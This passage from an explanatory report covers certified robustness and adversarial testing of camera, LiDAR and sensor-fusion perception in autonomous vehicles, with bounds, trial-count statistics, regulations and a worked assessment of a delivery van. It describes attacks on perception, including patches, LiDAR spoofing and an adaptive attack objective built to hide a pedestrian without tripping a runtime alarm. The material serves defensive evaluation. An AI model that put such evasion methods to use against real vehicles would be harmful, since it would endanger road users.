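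The exact theorem agrees with this calculation. If *q* is the chance that a sample is clean, and *p*_A and *p*_B are the vote shares of the leader and the runner-up, the condition for altered elements becomes:

*p*_A − *p*_B ≥ 2 × (1 − *q*) + rounding terms

The rounding terms are negligible here because there are more than 10 trillion possible samples. A few votes give only an estimate of the true shares, so the theorem uses a cautious lower limit for *p*_A and upper limit for *p*_B.

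### Emotions and roads

Wang and colleagues first tested MMCert on recognising emotions in 3.6-second clips of actors speaking. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 audio samples, and the model received 5 frames and 1,000 audio samples at a time. With 8 frames and 8 audio samples altered, MMCert certified the correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. An earlier method, which pools the video frames and audio samples before sampling from them, certified none.

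With 10 of each altered, MMCert also certified none, because each clip got only 100 votes. At the confidence level the researchers chose, even 100 identical votes prove a margin of only about 0.83 when there are seven emotions. MMCert needs a margin of 0.78 for eight changes in each modality and 0.93 for ten. The earlier method would have needed 0.92 for eight, so it could not have certified any clip with 100 votes, and its 0% partly reflects the test settings. More votes would help both methods but would take longer.

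The second task was to mark the drivable road in KITTI scenes, using a colour image and a depth image. MMCert certified more than the earlier method at every combination of altered colour and depth pixels that the researchers tried. Their main measure, certified pixel accuracy, is an average over the whole image, so a high score does not show that the pixels around a pedestrian are certified.

In the road tests, when the adversary could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels, sampling 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels worked better than sampling 5,000 of each. A company should therefore sample least from the sensor that is easiest to attack, provided the model stays accurate enough.

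### Shifts and rotations of a car

MMCert certifies labels, but a detector also has to draw a box in the right place. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that a detector is harder to certify than a classifier because it outputs more than a single label.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify camera-LiDAR detectors with a technique called median smoothing. The software adds random noise to the image and the LiDAR points, runs the detector many times, and takes the median of each output. A limited change to the input can move this median only so far. If *M*_x and *M*_p are the sizes of the change to the image and to the points, and *σ*_x and *σ*_p are the standard deviations of the noise, the combined change is:

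*d* = √(*M*_x² / *σ*_x² + *M*_p² / *σ*_p²)

The median after the change is at least as high as the Φ(−*d*) percentile before it, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For *d* = 1, this is the 15.9th percentile. So if at least 84.1% of the noisy runs gave a van a confidence of 0.8 or more, no change of that size can push the median confidence below 0.8.

Moving a car by a metre changes too many pixels for this bound to cover in one step. Huang and colleagues therefore split the distances from 10 to 15 m into 500 intervals of 1 cm and certified each one separately. They did the same for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, in steps of 0.1 degrees. COMMIT then calculates the possible range of each number that describes the predicted box, and uses these ranges to find the smallest possible overlap with the true box.

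The tests used 62 scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, each with one car ahead. The paper's "AP@50" is the share of scenes in which the detected and true boxes overlap in more than half of the total volume they cover. It is not the average precision used elsewhere for detectors. The table gives this share for a car placed anywhere from 10 to 11 m away.

| Smoothed detector | Sensors | Worst result found by testing | Certified |
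|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | Camera and LiDAR | 100% | 79.03% |
| FocalsConv | Camera and LiDAR | 100% | 0% |
| MonoCon | Camera | 77.42% | 41.94% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 100% | 0% |

The 0% for SECOND means that COMMIT could prove nothing, not that the detector failed. Huang and colleagues tested distances at 1 mm intervals and found no scene in which SECOND's box became too inaccurate. The proof may be too cautious because it combines the worst value of every number that describes the box, even if those values can't occur together. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a way to narrow such gaps between proven and observed robustness with tighter limits on how fast a model's output can change, but it does not cover sensor fusion.

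CLOCs does better than either single-sensor detector here, but fusion alone doesn't explain the result, because FocalsConv also combines both sensors and has no certified boxes. The ranking also changes with the type of movement. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, both CLOCs and the LiDAR-only SECOND reached 100%. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, CLOCs reached 53.23% and the other three had 0%.

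Proving that a system will detect an object doesn't prove that it will locate the object accurately. COMMIT proved that FocalsConv would detect the car in every scene, with a confidence of at least 0.8, at any rotation of up to 30 degrees. But tests showed that rotations beyond 10 degrees could make its bounding box too inaccurate in every scene. For CLOCs at 10 to 11 m, COMMIT certified detection in 67.74% of scenes, so at most 42 of the 62 scenes can have guarantees for both detection and position.

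These results don't cover patches, which change the image without moving the car, or spoofing, which adds false LiDAR points without changing the image. The adversary in COMMIT chooses only a distance or an angle, and both sensors then record a real car in that position.

The underlying noise bound does apply to any small change, but the change must be very small. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and *σ*_x = 0.5, turning a single pixel from black to white gives a *d* of about 3.5. The detector would then have to pass in about 99.97% of noisy runs, and the 1,000 runs per interval are too few to prove that rate.

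The proof also assumes that within each tiny interval, no two positions produce sensor data that differ more than the data from its two ends do. Huang and colleagues checked this on randomly chosen pairs of images but could not prove it. Even if the assumption is right, the certificates hold with only 95% confidence.

### How many false sensors a filter can tolerate

For position filters and similar estimators, there is a certificate that places no limit on the size of the false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, studied a linear system without noise:

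*x*_next = *Ax* and *y* = *Cx* + *e*

Here *x* is the true state, *y* contains the sensor readings, and *e* is zero except at the corrupted sensors. An estimator can always recover the state despite *s* corrupted sensors if and only if the remaining readings would still determine the state no matter which 2*s* sensors were removed. The journal version of the paper appeared in 2014.

The number is 2*s* rather than *s* because the estimator has no information about which sensors are false. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2*s* sensors. In the first state, an adversary could make half of those 2*s* sensors show their second-state readings. In the second state, an adversary could make the other half show their first-state readings. Both attacks would give identical readings, so no algorithm could tell the states apart.

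The three power meters from the earlier example measure *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. Removing two of them leaves one reading for two unknowns, so the system can't tolerate even one false meter. If the readings are 10, 4 and 9, any one of the three could be wrong:

| False meter | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 4 |
| Second | 10 | 1 |
| Third | 10 | 4 |

A fourth meter that measures *x*₁ + *x*₂ solves the problem, because any two of the four now determine both unknowns. If the true values are 10 and 4, the correct readings are 10, 4, 6 and 14. If the adversary changes the first reading to 13, the other three still agree on 10 and 4, but any three that include the altered reading are inconsistent.

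Taking readings over time can also help. Two readings from one position sensor are enough to calculate a vehicle's speed, so a system with three such sensors can tolerate one false sensor even though both position and speed are unknown. A speed sensor can't determine an unknown starting position, however long it runs.

The delivery van's position filter therefore fails the test for *s* = 1. Removing the satellite receiver and the LiDAR map matching leaves only inertial readings, which show how the van moved but not where it is. A trusted starting position would help only until the inertial errors built up. To tolerate one false source for longer, the van needs a third independent source of absolute position.

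Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi prove that a system can only ever tolerate manipulation of fewer than half its sensors, the same limit as for the median of several nodes. They also prove that almost all linear systems reach the highest whole number below half. Here "almost all" refers to systems with arbitrary numbers in *A* and *C*, but real systems often contain exact zeros. The van's system does, for example, because its inertial sensor doesn't respond to position.

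The result also assumes that the adversary controls the same sensors throughout. *Sparsity in control problems*, a review from October 2026, justifies this on the grounds that taking over a sensor takes time, and gives the same 2*s* condition. Assuming no noise is a bigger simplification, because false readings small enough to look like noise can still shift a real filter's estimate, as in the drift attack.

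### When the 2*s* condition fails

A system that fails the condition may still have some defence. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) summarises two cases. If the state can still be recovered after removing any *s* sensors, a finite number of states fit the readings. If it can't, infinitely many may fit.

The three meters belong to the first group because any two of them determine both unknowns. The table above lists the three possible states. The 2025 paper looks for control actions that are safe for every possible state. For the van, this might mean braking gently, if that is safe at both the satellite and LiDAR positions.

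*State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) instead compares the states that different groups of sensors produce and looks for one that several groups share. It also works out when an attack can make several groups agree on the same false state. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends sensor removal to nonlinear systems and notes that engineers can check the property before the system goes into use. None of these methods certifies a learned detector, because they need explicit equations for how the state changes and what each sensor should measure.

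### Certified budgets and physical attacks

In the emotion tests, the 8 altered video frames last about a quarter of a second, but the 8 audio samples last only 0.36 ms. An adversary who played a sound for one second would alter more than 22,000 samples.

The road tests have a similar problem. Each image has 465,750 pixels. With Wang and colleagues' sample sizes, a certificate is possible only if the adversary alters at most 31 pixels in each image, and the limit is lower with just 100 votes. The half-metre panel in the earlier roadside example covers about 630 camera pixels at 10 m and about 40 at 40 m. To tolerate 630 altered colour pixels, MMCert could use no more than about 510 colour pixels per sample, even if the depth image were untouched.

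Part of the difficulty is that MMCert allows the altered pixels to be anywhere, whereas a panel covers one connected area. Wang and colleagues cite PatchCleanser, a certified defence designed for patches, but it works only for image classifiers.

The limit for depth is more realistic. If the colour image is untouched, the same sample sizes could in principle allow for about 320 altered depth pixels. The van's threat model allows 200 false LiDAR points, although one false point may alter several pixels if the software fills the gaps between points.

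| Certificate | Changes covered | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| MMCert, emotions | Up to 8 video frames and 8 audio samples in the reported result | 100 model runs per clip |
| MMCert, roads | At most 31 pixels in each image | 100 model runs per frame |
| COMMIT, distance | One car, placed 10 to 15 m away | 500,000 model runs per scene |
| COMMIT, rotation | One car, turned up to 30 degrees | 600,000 model runs per scene |
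| Secure estimation | Any error in *s* sensors | Up to 2^*p* checks for *p* sensors |

If one run takes 20 ms, 100 runs take 2 seconds, during which the van travels 20 m. Running them in parallel reduces this time but needs more hardware. At 20 ms per run, certifying one scene over the full range of distances in COMMIT takes about 2.8 hours.

Huang and colleagues point out that this certification happens before the vehicle goes into use, and they describe the smoothed detector itself as efficient. *LipSSD*, however, describes median smoothing as hard to deploy where delay is critical. Both assessments can be right for different vehicles, since the detector has to run several times per frame and the acceptable delay depends on speed. The method in *LipSSD* constrains parts of a detector to limit how quickly the output can change as the input changes. This keeps the detector fast, but it is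 meant to improve results under attack, not to provide a complete certificate.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying image classifiers nearly ten times faster by using a linear approximation of the model near each input. A similar speed-up may be possible for COMMIT, but it would still leave about 50,000 runs per scene, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a fusion detector.

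The amount of computation needed for secure estimation depends on the number of sensors. Four position sources need at most 16 checks, which a laptop can do almost instantly, but checking every combination of the 1,122 meters on the largest test grid is infeasible. Finding the false sensors is also very hard in general, so Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi propose a faster method that minimises the total size of the disagreements instead of the number of sensors that disagree. When every sensor measures the same single quantity once, this method gives the median. In other systems it may tolerate fewer false sensors than the 2*s* condition allows, so the company has to certify the algorithm it runs as well as the layout of its sensors.

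## Judging whether the defences hold

Certificates so far cover only small changes, so most claims that a fusion system is robust rest on tests. Judging such a claim requires knowing how hard the testers tried to break the system and whether they measured anything relevant to real driving.

### Attacks designed against the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the tester designs after the defence is completely specified, with only the threat model as a limit. If engineers then change the defence, the tester has to design a new attack.

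For the delivery van, this means giving the tester the runtime check and its alarm threshold as well as the detector. The tester can then search for a change that hides a pedestrian without setting off the alarm:

minimise over *δ* ∈ Δ: confidence(*x* + *δ*) + *λ* × max(0, score(*x* + *δ*) − threshold)

The first term is the detector's confidence that the pedestrian is there. The second is zero as long as the check's score stays below the threshold, and *λ* sets the penalty for exceeding it.

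An attack that ignores the defence is useful only as a sanity check, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). An adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence, should almost always do much better. If the two get similar results, the adaptive attack is probably badly designed. Many academic evaluations of language-model defences still rely on attacks that don't adapt, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

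The tester should also count the scenes in which at least one attack succeeds. If one attack hides the pedestrian in 40 of 100 scenes and another does so in 40 others, each has a success rate of 40%, but an adversary who picks the right attack for each scene succeeds in 80%.

All of this has to be repeated for every combination of sources in the threat model.

### Wrong detections and wrong actions

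A missed detection is dangerous only if it changes what the vehicle does. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and maps the conditions under which a sensor error gets through fusion, tracking and planning. For example, a false car created by LiDAR spoofing has to appear very close to cause hard braking directly, and spoofing an object within 5 m is difficult against modern sensors. But a false car farther away can have the same effect if it moves, because the prediction software may predict that it will enter the vehicle's lane. These maps are based on expert judgement and give no success rates.

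Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop-sign detection also change how a car drives. They printed signs with three published attacks, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and recorded how often four camera detectors found them at each distance. They then simulated a car that missed the signs at the same rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controls, and drove ten times at each of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph).

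The attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against the detectors alone, but none of them made the car run a stop sign at any speed where it reliably stopped for an unaltered one. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to stop. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure also includes ordinary failures. The detector in that test, YOLOv2, never found even the normal sign from more than 20 m away, and five of the nine distance bands lie beyond that. By the same scoring, a normal sign would have an "attack success rate" of about 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points. A tester should subtract the failures that occur without an attack. For a fusion system, this baseline should also include common faults, such as a dirty lens or a disconnected sensor.

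However, the average violation rate rose from 0% to about 70% when the researchers redesigned the attacks to work best between the distance at which the detector first finds the sign and the last point at which the simulated car can still brake. With gentler braking at 35 mph, one of the original attacks also made the car run the sign in 20% of runs under one set of tracker settings and 50% under another, but in none when the car braked harder. In a separate test on pedestrians wearing a patterned T-shirt, even the original attack caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%.

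### Commercial cars and their memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested commercially available cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They drove four popular models at 5 mph past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park. They used three attack methods, each tuned separately on two publicly available detectors, and five pairings of car and sign, and ran each of the 30 combinations three times.

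Of the 30 combinations, two worked every time, both against stop-sign recognition in the same model of car, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested the attacks mostly on academic models.

One likely reason is that the cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed a normal sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there.

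To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign in only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of approaches. An attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to work only once, so even with an independent 10% chance at each moment, it succeeds in about 65% of approaches.

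Both studies concern only cameras. In a fusion system, data from the other sensors may correct an error, so the error's effect on driving is even harder to predict from a detector's score.

### Closed-loop tests of fusion systems

In a closed-loop test, such as a simulator run, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors measure next. An open-loop test on recorded data can give a different ranking, as *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) found for driving planners. Of the training sets compared, one set of adversarial traffic scenes gave the DiffusionDrive planner its lowest collision rate on recorded data. In closed-loop tests, training on that set slightly raised the planner's collision rate, from 37.5% to 38.8%. The study did not attack any sensors, but detection tests on recordings, such as those by Zhou and colleagues, also do not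 establish whether their results would hold in closed-loop tests.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving models that combine cameras with LiDAR. They altered only the camera images and ran the models in a simulator on one 1,130 m route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence. This table shows the scores when an attack blurred some or all of the images.

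| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.13 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Genuine LiDAR data did not protect either model from constant blur. But other results in the study are erratic. Under strong electromagnetic interference, Transfuser scored 21.6 when the attack hit every 11th frame and 100 when it hit every fourth. Interfuser scored 100 under some attacks, higher than its score without an attack.

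Each score appears to come from a single run, and one red-light offence reduces a perfect score to 70. Many of the differences could therefore be due to chance, though the collapse under constant blur is hard to explain that way. The published results don't include a run with the cameras switched off, so they don't show whether false images did more harm than missing ones.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao traced how a small error grows in shared perception. On recorded data, false shifts of up to 0.5 m per frame led to a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which the prediction software increased to about 3 to 5 m. In their closed-loop runs, the attacks that caused false braking slowed the victim by 11.7 km/h on average. In the four runs with delayed braking, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

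There is less evidence from real vehicles, which matches the shortage of real-world tests that Khan and colleagues found in their 48 studies. Yahia and colleagues tested their mirror attack on a Kia Soul, sometimes with Autoware driving, but the detector used only LiDAR. Zhu and colleagues drove a car with three kinds of sensor towards their panels but measured detection, not braking. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) coordinated false camera and LiDAR data but inserted both digitally instead of building the attack hardware.

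*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, but this was a researchers' demonstration against a camera system. None of these studies documents a hostile attack on a deployed learned fusion system. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, since crash investigators may have no reason to look for one.

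### Accuracy, false alarms and delay

A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a vehicle that doesn't move will never hit a pedestrian. Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's safety controller for its smaller losses under attack. But Interfuser also drove slowly and stopped unnecessarily, and even without an attack it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that recognises attacks by comparing overlapping camera views and consecutive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 ms per sample. However, the detector had trained on the same three kinds of attack, and the test attacks were not designed to evade it. The researchers argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, but one of their three attacks alters the digital image directly, so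 it wouldn't need such patterns.

Even if a test on 1,780 independent samples produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At the simulator's 20 frames per second, that rate would produce about 120 false alarms an hour.

PoseGuard also detected the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs by Zhang, Zhang and Mao, but every attack used the amplification that it checks for.

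The delay that matters runs from the first false frame to the moment the van starts to brake, including any wait for repeated alarms.

### How many trials are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in all of *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest success rate still compatible with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

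*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, none successful | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A company that reports no successful attacks in 20 trials has not ruled out an attack that works about one time in seven. In the tests of commercial cars, each combination had only three runs, so any one of the 28 that never worked could have a true success rate of up to 63%, and either of the two that always worked could have a rate as low as 37%.

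Pooling the runs would narrow the range for the average success rate, but that average understates the risk from an adversary who knows which attack suits which car. Such an adversary would have succeeded in three runs out of three, compared with an overall rate of 6.67%.

The same is true of places. Suppose an attack always works at one of the van's 20 junctions and never at the others. Twenty trials at randomly chosen junctions would miss that one 36% of the time, while one trial at each junction would find it. Testers should use quick tests to look for the weakest conditions, then run new trials there. They can't estimate the success rate from the trials they used to choose the place, because it may have looked weak partly by luck.

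An adversary can also try again. An attack with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

### What the rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no maximum attack success rate.

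The EU AI Act also does not apply directly to most road vehicles. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Act reaches them through existing vehicle rules, which the European Commission supplements with detailed acts. When those acts deal with AI safety components, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. It is unclear which vehicle parts count as safety components, because machinery law defines these as parts the machine can work without, such as an emergency stop, whereas almost every part of an automated vehicle that affects safety is also needed for driving.

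The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties had moved to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A van manufacturer cannot tell from either date when the vehicle rules themselves will change.

UN Regulation 155 applies directly to vehicles in countries that have adopted it. A manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity, and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, test its security measures before approval and monitor for attacks afterwards. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed satellite signals and false messages from other vehicles. It requires "sufficient" testing but doesn't specify a number of trials.

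ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a voluntary specification for AI safety in road vehicles. Developers who follow it give a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough, with evidence on training data, testing and monitoring in use. It mainly covers unintended failure, and a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers vehicle cybersecurity.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that older vehicle tests use a few fixed conditions, so a manufacturer could tune a system to the standard test dummy. Newer rules for automated driving cover a range of conditions and allow authorities to retest vehicles already on the market. This approach is closer to what security testing needs, because an adversary won't limit attacks to the conditions in a published test.

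SABER, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to build a team that attacks military AI systems under operational conditions to find their weaknesses.

### Assessing the delivery van

Suppose the supplier of the delivery van makes two claims about it and provides test results for each.

| Claim | Evidence | Judgement | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van stops for a pedestrian when someone has covered its camera | 300 independent track approaches at up to 10 m/s, at 30 varied locations; it stopped every time | Supported: failure rate below 1% in these conditions | None until the sensors, software or routes change |
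| No roadside object up to 1 m across can make the van hit a pedestrian | 20 track approaches past a patch optimised against the camera model; no collisions | Not supported: a rate of 14% is still possible, and the attack ignored the LiDAR, the radar and the runtime check | An adaptive attack on all three sensors, then 59 approaches at the weakest location |

The supplier also has to reword the second claim, because no number of trials can prove that no such object exists. It could instead claim that the strongest attack its testers found succeeds in less than 5% of approaches.

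To test the new claim, testers who know exactly how the defence works use recordings and a simulator to narrow down the candidate objects, then build the worst one for the track. If the van avoids the pedestrian dummy in all 59 approaches, the claim is supported for that object and location. If the supplier wants to allow for one collision, it has to plan for 93 approaches before testing starts.

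The testers also run the same approaches with an ordinary object of the same size, with and without the dummy. Then the van drives its normal routes for 100 hours. If it makes no false stops, its true rate of false stops is probably below 3 per 100 hours. A van that passes the attack test only because it brakes for every roadside object will fail this one.
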